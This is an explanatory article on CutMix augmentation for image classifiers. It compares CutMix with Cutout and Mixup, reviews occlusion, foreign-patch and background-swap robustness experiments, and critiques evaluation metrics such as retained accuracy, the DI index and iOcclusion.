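# Cut-and-mix augmentation and the robustness of image classifiers to occlusion and out-of-context content

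## What cut-and-mix augmentation does and what it is tested against

Cut-and-mix augmentation is a way to train image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The trainer makes a new picture by replacing a region of one image with a region of another, and splits the label between the two classes. If a rectangle from a cat photograph covers a quarter of a dog photograph, the label becomes 75% dog and 25% cat. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known form, which pastes one rectangle and divides the label by area.

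Pictures like these resemble some of the hard cases for a classifier in practical use, where something covers part of an object or the frame contains things that do not belong there. It is therefore reasonable to expect a network trained on them to perform better in such cases. Whether it does depends on which kind of altered picture is tested, and may also depend on the type of network.

### Labels, over-fitting and augmentation

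An image classifier assigns a probability to each class based on an image's pixels. In supervised learning, it learns from images that people have labeled with the correct class. The usual dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 1,000 classes. Each label is one-hot, meaning a row of 1,000 numbers with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. A loss function, usually cross-entropy, measures how far the probabilities are from the label, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

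A low average penalty on the training pictures does not guarantee a low penalty on new ones. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup* that a large network can achieve a low training penalty by memorising the training set. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, call the ability to classify unseen images generalisation, and the failure to do so over-fitting. Augmentation is a standard remedy that makes extra training examples from the existing ones.

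Older augmentation methods change a single image without making its label wrong, for instance by mirroring it or cropping it slightly. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these from methods that combine several examples, which need a rule for combining the labels as well as the pixels. CutMix combines examples, but it draws on one method of each kind.

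### Cutout and Mixup

Cutout blanks out a square of the training image and leaves the label unchanged. DeVries and Taylor (2017) designed it with occlusion in mind, in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*. Objects in real scenes are often partly hidden, and a network that relies on a few distinctive features will fail when those features are out of view. Their first version covered the features that had activated most strongly in the network, but they chose a fixed-size square at a random position because it was simpler and worked just as well.

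The size of the square matters more than its shape. On CIFAR-10, which has 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, DeVries and Taylor settled on a 16×16 square, a quarter of the image. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, 8×8 worked best. Accuracy fell as the square grew beyond the best size, eventually dropping below that of a network trained without Cutout. They also found it critical to let the square extend past the edge of the image. The network, they argue, needs some training examples in which most of the image is visible, and an overhanging square covers less of it.

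Mixup hides nothing. It blends two whole images pixel by pixel and splits the label in the same ratio:

x = λxA + (1 − λ)xB

y = λyA + (1 − λ)yB

Here xA and xB are the two images, yA and yB are their one-hot labels, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The trainer draws a new λ each time from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. When α is small, most values fall near 0 or 1, so most blends look almost like one of the originals, and as α shrinks towards zero Mixup approaches ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR and between 0.2 and 0.4 on ImageNet, where large values made the network underfit. They wanted the network's output to change smoothly and linearly between training examples, and were not trying to address occlusion.

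Yun and colleagues argued that Cutout wastes pixels, because the network learns nothing from the blanked square. Mixup uses every pixel, but they objected that its blended images are locally ambiguous and don't look like real photographs. CutMix fills Cutout's blanked square with a patch from a second image and, like Mixup, splits the label between the two images.

| Method | What happens to a picture of a dog | Label | What stands where dog pixels were |
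|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | A square goes blank | Dog 1 | Nothing |
| Mixup | The whole picture blends with a picture of a cat | Dog λ, cat 1 − λ | Dog and cat superimposed |
| CutMix | A rectangle from the cat picture replaces the same rectangle of the dog picture | Dog λ, cat 1 − λ, by area | Part of the cat picture |

### CutMix step by step

The formula for CutMix looks like that of Mixup, with a mask in place of the single number that weights the pixels:

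x = M ⊙ xA + (1 − M) ⊙ xB

y = λyA + (1 − λ)yB

M is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image, and ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The new picture takes its pixels from image A where M is 1 and from the same coordinates of image B where M is 0. Lewy and Mańdziuk use this formula for both families, since setting every entry of M to λ instead gives Mixup. They add that Cutout amounts to mixing with an empty image, although it leaves the label unchanged.

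The zeros of M form a box. To size it, the trainer draws λ from Beta(α, α) with α = 1, which makes all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The box is W√(1 − λ) wide and H√(1 − λ) high, where W and H are the width and height of the image. Its area is therefore (1 − λ)WH, which is the share intended for image B. The centre of the box is equally likely to fall anywhere in the image.

If the draw gives λ = 0.75 for an image of 224×224 pixels, the usual size on ImageNet, each side of the box is √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 times the side of the image, so the box measures 112×112 pixels. If the box lies wholly inside the image, it covers 25% of the pixels, and the label is 0.75 for class A and 0.25 for class B.

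The box may also overhang. Suppose that its centre lands on the left edge, halfway up. Half of the box now falls outside the picture, and the pasted strip is only 56 pixels wide and 112 high, or 12.5% of the image. A label of 0.75 and 0.25 would overstate image B. The code in the appendix of the CutMix paper deals with this by clipping the box at the border and then resetting λ to the exact share of pixels that image A keeps, which is 0.875. A box centred on a corner would lose three quarters of its area, and λ would become 0.9375. (The same pseudo-code omits the factors W and H from the sides of the box. Taken literally it would give a box less than one pixel wide, so the formulas in the main text must be the intended ones.)

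Clipping reduces the average pasted share from half the picture to about 32%. The average is half before clipping because λ is uniform between 0 and 1. If the box's sides are a fraction s of the image's sides, clipping removes an average of s²/4 of the image's width and the same fraction of its height from the box, so the expected pasted share is (s − s²/4)². Averaging this over all draws of λ gives the 32% figure. CutMix pictures therefore keep roughly two thirds of image A on average, though some draws leave only a thin frame of it.

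The network processes training images in mini-batches, which held 256 images each in Yun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. The code shuffles a copy of the mini-batch and pairs each image with whichever one lands in its place, so the second image needs no extra loading. The published pseudo-code uses one λ and one box for the whole batch.

With a split label, the cross-entropy penalty becomes −λ ln pA − (1 − λ) ln pB, where pA and pB are the probabilities that the network gives to the two classes. For λ = 0.75, the penalty is smallest, at about 0.56, when the network outputs exactly 0.75 and 0.25. If the network recognises the dog but nearly ignores the patch, outputting 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty is about 1.16. CutMix therefore trains a network to recognise both contents from partial views and estimate how much of the frame each takes up, rather than to disregard the intruding patch.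 The label weights depend only on area, so a rectangle of empty sky from a photograph of a bird still counts as bird.

### Two kinds of network

Most of the early work on these methods used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels underneath at each position, so each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones, so the region of the image that can influence a given value grows with depth. Because the weights are the same at every position, a cow's ear produces the same response in the top left corner as in the middle, only shifted.

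The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 picture becomes a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a learned code for the patch's position, and passes the results through layers of attention. Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every patch. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all patches, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values into a new description of the patch. An extra entry, the class token, gathers information from the patches in the same way, and the model uses it to classify the picture. Because each patch is compared with all the others, two patches at opposite corners can influence each other in the first layer.

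Convolutional networks and vision transformers differ in inductive bias, the tendency of a network to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Every layer of a convolutional network is built to process neighbouring parts of an image together. In a vision transformer, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, the position codes at first carry no information about which patches lie side by side, so the network has to learn spatial relations from examples and needs a lot of training data. Trained on ImageNet without strong regularisation, their transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and they caught up only when pre-trained on 14 to 300 million images.

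There is reason to expect a pasted patch to disturb the two kinds differently. In a convolutional network, kernels that straddle the seam mix two unrelated pictures and may detect an edge that exists in neither. With a 7×7 kernel and the 112×112 box from the example, about 5% of kernel positions straddle the seam. Positions far from the box are unaffected at first, but the disturbance spreads as deeper layers combine larger regions.

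In a vision transformer, the result depends on where the edges of the pasted box fall. If the box lines up with the patch grid, it replaces exactly 49 of the 196 patches and leaves the rest unchanged. If it is off by half a patch in both directions, it replaces 36 patches entirely and another 28 partly. Attention could in principle give all the foreign patches a weight close to zero, which would make the transformer the more robust of the two. But attention also lets a conspicuous foreign patch affect every other patch, and the class token, from the first layer on, and the architecture alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

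Four models recur in the experiments:

- ResNet is the standard older convolutional network, built mostly from 3×3 kernels; its 50-layer version, ResNet-50, is the usual baseline.
- DeiT, from Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, has the architecture of the original vision transformer, with a training recipe that makes it work on ImageNet alone.
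- Swin, from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, is a vision transformer with 4×4-pixel patches that computes attention only inside local windows, shifts the windows between layers and merges neighbouring patches with depth.
- ConvNeXt, from Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, is a ResNet rebuilt step by step along the lines of Swin, with 7×7 kernels and no attention.

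Swin and ConvNeXt are more similar than their families suggest. Both start by dividing the image into 4×4-pixel patches, so Swin's default 7×7 window in the first stage and ConvNeXt's first 7×7 kernel each span 28×28 pixels. Unlike DeiT, neither can relate opposite corners of an image in its early layers. Comparing ConvNeXt with Swin therefore reveals more about convolution versus attention, and less about local versus global processing, than comparing ResNet with DeiT.

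Training recipes complicate any such comparison. The recipes for DeiT and ConvNeXt both include Mixup, CutMix and random erasing, which is similar to Cutout. The ConvNeXt paper reports that training an ordinary ResNet-50 with the modern recipe raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. That recipe also uses a different optimiser and runs for 300 passes through the data instead of 90. If a downloaded DeiT, which was trained with CutMix, differs in robustness from a ResNet-50 trained with an older recipe without CutMix, the difference could come from the architecture, CutMix or anything else in the recipe.

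### Three tests: hidden parts, foreign patches, swapped backgrounds

People use "robustness" to mean success on several kinds of altered images. Three kinds matter for cut-and-mix augmentation, and a picture of a cow can illustrate them all.

In the first picture, a fence hides part of the cow. This is occlusion, and the classifier has to identify the object from the part that is still visible. Some tests use photographs in which a real item blocks part of the object. Others blank out a region of the image, which is easier to control but leaves a patch that would not appear in a real photograph.

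In the second picture, a rectangle cut from an image of a car covers the cow's flank. A foreign patch hides as much of the cow as a blank of the same size would, and it also adds evidence for a wrong answer. The test normally counts only "cow" as correct.

The third picture shows the whole cow on a beach. To swap a background, the tester keeps every pixel of the object and takes the surroundings from another image. This removes the pasture that appears with most cows in the training photographs.

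A classifier can pass two of these tests and fail the third. One that relies on green grass to identify cows will do well when the cow is behind the fence, because plenty of grass shows between the rails, but badly when the cow is on the beach. One that identifies cows only by their heads will do well on the beach but badly when a fence post hides the head. A classifier that recognizes cows from any angle and in any setting may still output "car" when a wheel and a headlight appear in the frame, because its training never required it to weigh one object against another.

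The training methods affect results on the three tests differently, sometimes in opposite directions. DeVries and Taylor wanted Cutout to make the network "take more of the image context into consideration", so that it could recognise an object whose main features were hidden. Using context helps with the cow behind the fence but could hurt with the cow on the beach, where the context points to the wrong class.

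CutMix images most closely resemble those in the foreign-patch test, which also pastes in a piece of another image, so a good score on that test may partly reflect familiarity with straight seams and pasted rectangles. However, the training target and the test's scoring disagree when the patch is large. If a patch from a car image covers a quarter of a cow image, a network that fits the CutMix target perfectly assigns 0.75 to "cow" and 0.25 to "car", and the test counts this as correct. If the patch covers more than half of the image, the same network gives "car" the higher probability, which the test counts as a mistake.

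CutMix could either improve or reduce a classifier's robustness to swapped backgrounds. It regularly puts part of one scene inside another, which might weaken the association between objects and their usual surroundings. But it also assigns a share of the label to rectangles that contain only surroundings, which might strengthen it. Yun and colleagues tested blanked regions and pasted patches but not swapped backgrounds, so their results don't show whether CutMix helps or hurts in that case.

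### Clean accuracy and retained accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gives the correct class the highest probability. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Retained accuracy is accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy. A network that classifies 80% of unaltered images and 60% of occluded images correctly has a retained accuracy of 75%.

The division matters because augmentation usually raises clean accuracy, and a more accurate classifier tends to get more altered pictures right even if it is just as sensitive to the alteration. Using the ResNet-50 figures above, if occlusion of a given severity left the network with 75% of its clean accuracy under either recipe, the old recipe would score 57.1% on the occluded pictures and the new one 59.1%. That two-point gain would benefit anyone who uses the network, but all of it would come from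 better classification in general.

Retained accuracy can also mislead on its own. A network with 60% clean accuracy that keeps 54% on altered pictures retains 90%, but it is still less accurate on those pictures than a network that falls from 80% to 60%. Guessing also inflates the ratio when there are few classes. With ten equally common classes, guessing scores 10%, so a network with 80% clean accuracy would retain 12.5% even if the alteration destroyed all the information in the pictures. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that figure would be close to zero.

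## The first occlusion tests: CutMix on convolutional networks

The claim that mixing images makes a classifier robust to occlusion goes back to the 2019 paper that introduced CutMix. Yun and colleagues took their reasoning from Cutout. If training often hides the most informative part of an object, such as a person's head, the network has to learn from the rest, such as the legs. CutMix does this to two objects at once, so the network cannot rely on a single part of either.

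They tested the idea on convolutional networks, as did the two follow-up studies of 2019 and 2021 described below.

### Four ways to train a ResNet-50

Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ordinary crops and flips, then again with Cutout, Mixup or CutMix added. Each run lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, because they had found that these methods take longer to converge. The Cutout square measured 112×112 pixels, a quarter of the image. For Mixup they tried α = 0.5 and α = 1 and kept α = 1, which did better.

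Top-1 error, which is 100% minus accuracy, was 23.68% for the baseline, 22.93% with Cutout, 22.58% with Mixup and 21.40% with CutMix. CutMix reduced error by 2.28 points, slightly more than the 1.99-point reduction from replacing the baseline with a 152-layer ResNet, and it added almost no computation to training. It also reduced the error of a 101-layer ResNet from 21.87% to 20.17%.

These are the lowest errors reached at any point during training, measured on the validation images that also serve as the test set, so they are all a little too low. Reporting the lowest error probably helps the baseline most, because its validation error began to rise about halfway through training.

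On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, the CutMix paper's comparison with Cutout has a weakness because it used a 16×16 square for Cutout, although DeVries and Taylor had found 8×8 to be best. Cutout had a slightly higher error rate than no augmentation (16.53% against 16.45%), while CutMix reached 14.47%. An 8×8 square might have narrowed the gap between Cutout and CutMix.

The CutMix paper also tested variants of the method on CIFAR-100. Giving the whole label to whichever image filled more of the picture removed most of the gain, with an error of 15.89%. Splitting the label equally regardless of area gave 15.17%, and drawing the box's position from a distribution centred on the middle of the picture gave 15.95%. The split label and the varied position therefore both matter for clean accuracy. The paper did not test these variants on occluded images, so it is unknown which ingredient matters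 for robustness to occlusion.

### Black squares and black borders

To test occlusion, Yun and colleagues edited the ImageNet validation images in two ways. In centre occlusion, they set every pixel inside a central square to zero (black). In boundary occlusion, they kept the square and set everything outside it to zero. The side of the square ranged from 0 to 224 pixels, the full width of the image. A square with a side of 112 pixels hides a quarter of the image in centre occlusion and leaves only that quarter visible in boundary occlusion.

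Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a central square usually covers the object first, while a black border covers its surroundings first. In a photo of a cow in a pasture, the square may hide the cow and leave the pasture visible. A classifier that depends heavily on surroundings should therefore lose less accuracy with the square than with the border.

Cutout and CutMix substantially lowered the error in both versions, and CutMix did nearly as well as Cutout. Mixup improved only slightly on the baseline. The paper shows these results as curves without a table of values, so readers can rank the methods but only roughly estimate the gaps between them.

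CutMix's results were close to Cutout's, even though only the Cutout network had trained on images with blanked squares like those in the test. The CutMix network's improvement therefore can't come from familiarity with black pixels, and the partial-view argument offers a natural explanation. Black squares may be a poor substitute for real occluders, a doubt that later experiments address.

In a further test, Yun and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs of validation images and pasted the central square of one image into the other, again varying the square's size. Training with CutMix or Mixup lowered the error, while training with Cutout made almost no difference, despite its large gain on blank squares.

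However, the scoring was lenient. An answer counted as an error only when it matched neither of the two classes in the picture. If a square from a car picture covered the middle of a cow picture, "car" and "cow" were both correct. The test therefore shows that a CutMix-trained network can still name something in a composite picture, but not whether the pasted square misleads it.

### Class activation maps as evidence for wider use of the object

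If CutMix works by making a network use more of the object, the network should also do this on unaltered pictures. Yun and colleagues looked for this effect with class activation maps, which estimate how much each region of a picture contributes to the score for a class.

The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a grid of positions, each with a long list of feature values. The network averages every feature over the grid and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Averaging and weighting can change places without altering the result:

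score for class c = Σ_d w_cd · (average over positions of g_d) = average over positions of (Σ_d w_cd · g_d)

Here g_d is the value of feature d at a position, and w_cd is the weight that connects that feature to class c. The sum in the last bracket is a separate score for each position. These scores form the map when laid over the picture, and their average is the class score.

The paper's best-known illustration shows such maps for a Saint Bernard and a miniature poodle. In the Cutout image, the map for the Saint Bernard highlights its belly. In the CutMix image, the two maps highlight the two dogs in their separate parts of the picture. The maps come from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with neither method, so they show that such a network can recognise both dogs in a CutMix image, but not what training on these images changes.

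The localisation experiments do compare trained networks. The task is to draw a box around the object using a network that has learned only from class labels. Yun and colleagues kept the positions scoring at least 15% of the map's maximum and drew the tightest box around the largest connected region. They counted a picture as correct if the class was right and the overlap between this box and the true one was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together.

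On CUB-200-2011, a set of about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, the ResNet-50 baseline scored 49.41%, compared with 49.30% for Mixup, 52.78% for Cutout and 54.81% for CutMix. The differences were smaller on ImageNet: 46.30% for the baseline, 45.84% for Mixup, 46.69% for Cutout and 47.25% for CutMix.

The ImageNet gain may owe nothing to better maps. A picture counts only if the class is right, so a better classifier scores higher even if its boxes are no better. If the localisation networks classified as accurately as those in the main experiment, the baseline drew an acceptable box for 60.7% of the pictures it classified correctly, and the CutMix network for 60.1%. (The localisation networks were slightly modified and trained further, so this is only a rough check.)

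Three of the six CutMix researchers later helped re-examine the method more broadly. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) scored the maps separately from the classification and chose the best cut-off for each method, because a fixed cut-off can favour one method's maps over another's. Across three convolutional architectures and three datasets, CutMix averaged 0.5 points below plain class activation maps, or 0.2 points above them when the maps were scaled differently. When they repeated the original measure with ResNet-50 on the bird photographs, CutMix scored 54.5% and the plain network 56.1%, which reverses the 2019 result.

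Their re-examination may somewhat understate the benefit of CutMix, because they trained for 50 epochs on the birds, compared with 600 in the CutMix paper, and CutMix converges slowly. Still, a benefit that depends on the length of training and the choice of cut-off is weak evidence that CutMix-trained networks generally use more of the object.

Even a clear gain in localisation would be only limited evidence about inductive bias, because the networks compared here also differ in how well they classify. A wide map also doesn't show that the network can still classify an image when part of the mapped area is hidden. A network that adds up weak evidence from a bird's beak, wings and tail may have a wide map and still fail when the wings are hidden. The extra area may also lie outside the object. In an example from Choe and colleagues, pictures of ducks contain far more water than feet, so it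 may be reasonable for a classifier to score water above feet.

Occlusion tests bear on the question more directly, since they take a part away and count the errors. (A later proof about rare features approaches it mathematically.)

### The occlusion errors in figures

The same six researchers quantified the occlusion result in a workshop paper, *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2019). They centred a black square half the width of the image, which hid a quarter of the picture. They also combined the methods with label smoothing, which takes a small share of each label, typically 10%, and spreads it evenly over all the classes.

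The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 are below. The last column is worked out from the other two.

| Training | Clean error | Error with black centre square | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.68% | 46.01% | 70.7% |
| Label smoothing | 22.31% | 44.35% | 71.6% |
| Cutout | 22.93% | 29.72% | 91.2% |
| Cutout + label smoothing | 22.02% | 29.08% | 90.9% |
| Mixup | 22.58% | 44.20% | 72.1% |
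| Mixup + label smoothing | 22.41% | 42.31% | 74.4% |
| CutMix | 21.60% | 30.09% | 89.2% |
| CutMix + label smoothing | 21.87% | 31.51% | 87.7% |

CutMix raised accuracy on the occluded pictures by about 16 points, from 54.0% to 69.9%. Better classification in general accounts for only about 1.5 of those points, which is what the CutMix network would have gained if, like the baseline, it had kept 70.7% of its clean accuracy. The remaining 14 or so points reflect lower sensitivity to this occlusion.

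The gap of 0.37 points between Cutout and CutMix is too small to mean much. With 50,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.2 points for each figure, and differences between training runs would add more variation. The test also suits Cutout unusually well, because the black square is the same size as the one used in Cutout training.

The gap is wider on CIFAR-100. Chun and colleagues used PyramidNet-200, a deep relative of ResNet, and a 16×16 square, again the size of the Cutout training square. The square raised the baseline's error from 16.45% to 72.19%. With the same square, the error was 27.00% for Cutout, 32.16% for CutMix and 56.80% for Mixup. Mixup's improvement was much larger than on ImageNet, so its poor result there does not hold in general.

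CIFAR-100 also supplies a warning against inferring robustness from clean accuracy. ShakeDrop, a method that adds random noise inside the network during training, lowered the clean error to 15.08% but raised the occlusion error to 78.69%. (On ImageNet it lowered both.)

Adding label smoothing to CutMix raised its occlusion error by 1.4 points on ImageNet and 3.5 on CIFAR-100, but barely changed Cutout's. Chun and colleagues note that CutMix labels are already split between classes, and that smoothing them further makes the network's probabilities too low. They offer this to explain the network's poor calibration, though, and it doesn't obviously explain why the network misclassifies more occluded images.

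CutMix also helped against a simple adversarial attack, which makes small pixel changes chosen to raise the network's loss. It reduced the error on ImageNet under this attack from 91.85% to 69.04%. But on images altered by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, CutMix did slightly worse than the baseline, with a mean corruption error of 78.29 against 77.55. Mixup, which had helped little against the black squares, did best of the three mixing and erasing methods on these images, at 71.88.

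### Faces behind grey masks

The black square has no particular relation to the object it covers. Borges, de Campos and de Queiroz (2021), in *Towards robustness under occlusion for face recognition*, used occluders with more meaning. They trained a 101-layer ResNet to recognise 307 celebrities and tested it on 614 photographs, two of each person. They then covered parts of the test pictures in mid-grey, using eight shapes:

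- one eye
- the nose
- the area under a surgical mask
- the eyes and most of the hair
- one side of the face
- a pattern like a heavy watermark
- everything around the face
- the whole face

Without occlusion, the error was 17.91% for the ordinary network and 17.42% for the one trained with CutMix, a difference of only three of the 614 photographs. Every occluder except the one that covered only the surroundings at least doubled the ordinary network's error. The CutMix network had a lower error with all eight occluders, though neither network gave sensible answers when the whole face was covered. The errors for each occluder appear only as bars in a chart, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, although its direction is clear.

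The gain held for many shapes, most of them unlike a CutMix rectangle, which is encouraging. But the CutMix network trained for 70 epochs and the ordinary one for 25, because CutMix needed longer to reach a similar validation error, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training. The study also didn't compare CutMix with Cutout or Mixup, so it can't separate the effect of mixing from that of hiding parts of the face.

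Covering only the area around the face with grey made both networks worse, which Borges and colleagues had not expected. They concluded that the networks were using cues from outside the face, a dependence that CutMix had not removed. However, they noted that some useful features, such as hair and neck, lie near the edge of the picture.

A second remedy, filling in the hidden area with a generative model before classification, often helped the ordinary network. But it made the CutMix network worse when the occluder covered one eye, the eyes and hair, or one side of the face. In some of these pictures, the generated features changed the person's appearance, which apparently did more harm than a plain grey area.

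### From experiment to default

By 2026 CutMix was routinely used to train image classifiers. Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, call it the "de facto standard" among mixing methods. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, list the settings of eight training recipes from timm, a widely used library of image models, and seven of the recipes include CutMix.

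Researchers now usually pair CutMix with Mixup. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) follows the Swin recipe and applies one of the two, chosen with equal probability, to every batch. *Masked Swingers* (2026) does the same when fine-tuning a vision transformer, and *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses both as part of the standard DeiT settings. *ITNet* (2026) includes them in a setup it describes as standard large-scale practice. In *TreemapMix* (2026), the ImageNet setting labelled "No Aug" still applies Mixup and CutMix, because the label refers only to changes made to single images.

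CutMix is also still used with small convolutional networks. *VISTA* (2026) reports that CutMix raised the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 65.37% to 68.45%.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) applies CutMix to one large-kernel convolutional network and the smaller network trained to imitate it, but not to its ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt models. A recent network's architecture alone therefore doesn't show whether it was trained on mixed images.

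The 2019 occlusion figures also do not apply directly to these recipes. The original experiments added CutMix to crops and flips, and compared the result with a network trained without any mixing or erasing. A typical 2026 recipe applies CutMix to only about half of the batches and Mixup to the other half, and adds random erasing and label smoothing. Because random erasing is so similar to Cutout, it might by itself provide much of the robustness to black squares that the early papers measured.

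## Whether pasted patches measure robustness to real occlusion

A black square hides part of a picture, but it also adds straight edges, which a network may have learned to associate with a particular class. Accuracy under the square therefore depends both on how well the network manages without the hidden pixels and on whether the square resembles a feature of some class. The 2019 tests treated the square as if it only removed information.

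Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, illustrate the problem by imagining two classifiers that tell cats from trucks. One recognises cats only by their pointy ears, the other by the whole animal. If the ears are covered, the first fails for lack of evidence. The second should still succeed, but a large rectangle over the ears may have enough truck-like edges to make it answer "truck". Accuracy is then the same for both, although only the first classifier depends on the ears.

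### The data interference index

To look for this effect in real networks, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained an 18-layer variant of ResNet without mixing, with Mixup, with CutMix and with FMix. FMix is a cut-and-mix method that pastes irregular blobs instead of rectangles, with outlines taken from random wave patterns. They trained five networks per method, each from a different random start, then altered the test images and recorded which wrong answers became more common.

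In one test they cut each CIFAR-10 image into a 4×4 grid and shuffled the tiles. All five networks trained without mixing then mislabelled images as "truck" far more often. Shuffling creates long horizontal and vertical seams, and trucks have many such lines. On other datasets the class they wrongly chose more often was different but also boxy: "envelope" on ImageNet, "bag" on a set of small clothing pictures, and "lamp", "bus" or "table" on CIFAR-100, depending on tile size.

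The data interference index, or DI index, puts a number on this tendency. For each run, the experimenter counts how often each class appears as a wrong answer on the original images and on the altered ones, and keeps only the increases. Multiplying each increase by the number of classes makes datasets easier to compare. The dominant class is the one with the largest average increase over the five runs. The index is then

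DI = average over runs of [ (increase for the dominant class ÷ total increase over all classes) × average increase for the dominant class ]

As an invented example, suppose that covering 10,000 test images in ten classes produces 4,000 new errors, of which 3,000 are "truck". Those 3,000 errors are 30% of the test images, or 3 after multiplying by ten, and three quarters of the new errors, so the index is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. If the 4,000 errors were spread evenly over the ten classes, the index would be 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Because the index uses the average over all runs, it is high only when the same class dominates repeatedly. No fixed value counts as interference, so the index is useful only for comparing networks on the same task. For comparison, random pixel noise gave 0.09 for the CIFAR-10 networks trained without mixing.

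These are the CIFAR-10 results for several alterations:

| Alteration | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix | FMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 4×4 tiles | 2.82 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Large black rectangles that may overhang the image | 1.25 | 0.47 | 2.20 | 0.11 |
| Black rectangles of all sizes, fully inside the image | 5.71 | 0.51 | 2.88 | 0.77 |
| Patches of CIFAR-100 images covering 30% | 1.67 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

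CutMix has the highest index of the four methods with large black rectangles but the lowest with patterned patches. A plausible reason is that CutMix networks meet pasted pieces of photographs throughout training but never a large area of plain black. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett describe the networks trained without mixing or with Mixup as the ones at a disadvantage in the black-rectangle test. That fits FMix's low figures, but not CutMix's 2.20, nor its 3.46 on TinyImageNet, where the networks without mixing scored 0.52. (The TinyImageNet figure varied widely between runs.)

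The index also changes with details of the patch. In another test with patches from CIFAR-100, the networks trained without mixing scored only 0.18, compared with 1.67 before. Each value therefore applies only to a network paired with a particular occluder. This supports the main argument, but it makes the index a poor summary of a network.

The index rises with the number of new errors as well as with their concentration in one class. With the 30% patches, the CutMix networks made far fewer errors than those trained without mixing, and this alone would lower their index. If clean accuracy was about 95% for both, the published figures imply that the CutMix networks' errors were also less concentrated, with about 27% of new errors going to a single class, compared with about 60% without mixing.

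### A measure that uses the training images

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett also object that raw accuracy under occlusion makes weak classifiers look fragile. They split CIFAR-100 images into typical ones and unusual ones that a network tends to get right only if it has memorised a similar example. Raw accuracy under occlusion was much lower on the unusual images, but so was accuracy before occlusion, and the relative loss was the same. Retained accuracy would correct for this. It would not separate missing evidence from misleading edges, though, and their replacement, iOcclusion, is meant to deal with both problems:

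iOcclusion = |(training accuracy − test accuracy, both occluded) ÷ (training accuracy − test accuracy, both clean)|

The reasoning is that a robust network should still recognise its training images when a modest part of them is hidden, and should still classify them more accurately than new images. In a fragile network, accuracy on both sets quickly falls towards chance, and the gap between them closes. They used Grad-CAM, a relative of class activation maps, to choose which pixels to hide, and covered either the most or the least important regions with equal probability.

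The table below compares raw accuracy with iOcclusion on CIFAR-10, with patterned patches and 30% of the image covered.

| Training | Raw accuracy | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 47.97% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 58.65% | 0.57 |
| CutMix | 76.56% | 1.09 |
| FMix | 78.00% | 1.46 |

The four methods rank in the same order on both measures, so the early finding that CutMix helps with artificial occlusion holds on either one. The size of the benefit varies with the type of patch. A companion paper, *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion* (Marcu, 2022), reports raw accuracy under plain patches of the same area as 40.59% without mixing and 82.43% with CutMix. The advantage of CutMix was therefore about 42 points with plain patches and 29 with patterned ones. It was smaller with patterned patches because the networks without mixing did better on them than on plain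 patches, while the CutMix networks did worse.

Raw accuracy and iOcclusion lead to different conclusions about a variant of FMix that uses only three irregular masks, drawn before training. Networks trained this way are exposed to many partly covered images but few different outlines, so they remain sensitive to rectangular edges. Their raw accuracy was 60.79%, close to Mixup's, while their iOcclusion was 1.20, between those of CutMix and FMix. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett conclude that raw accuracy understates the variant's robustness. However, raw accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who expects rectangular occluders, and Marcu and Prügel-Bennett recommend testing on the actual occluders when these are known.

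The measure has weaknesses of its own, which a few invented networks make visible:

| Invented network | Training accuracy, clean → occluded | Test accuracy, clean → occluded | Retained accuracy | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the occluder | 100% → 100% | 95% → 95% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Loses half its accuracy | 100% → 50% | 95% → 45% | 47% | 1.0 |
| Loses little, mostly on new images | 100% → 98% | 95% → 90% | 95% | 1.6 |
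| Small clean gap | 96% → 92% | 95% → 90% | 95% | 2.0 |

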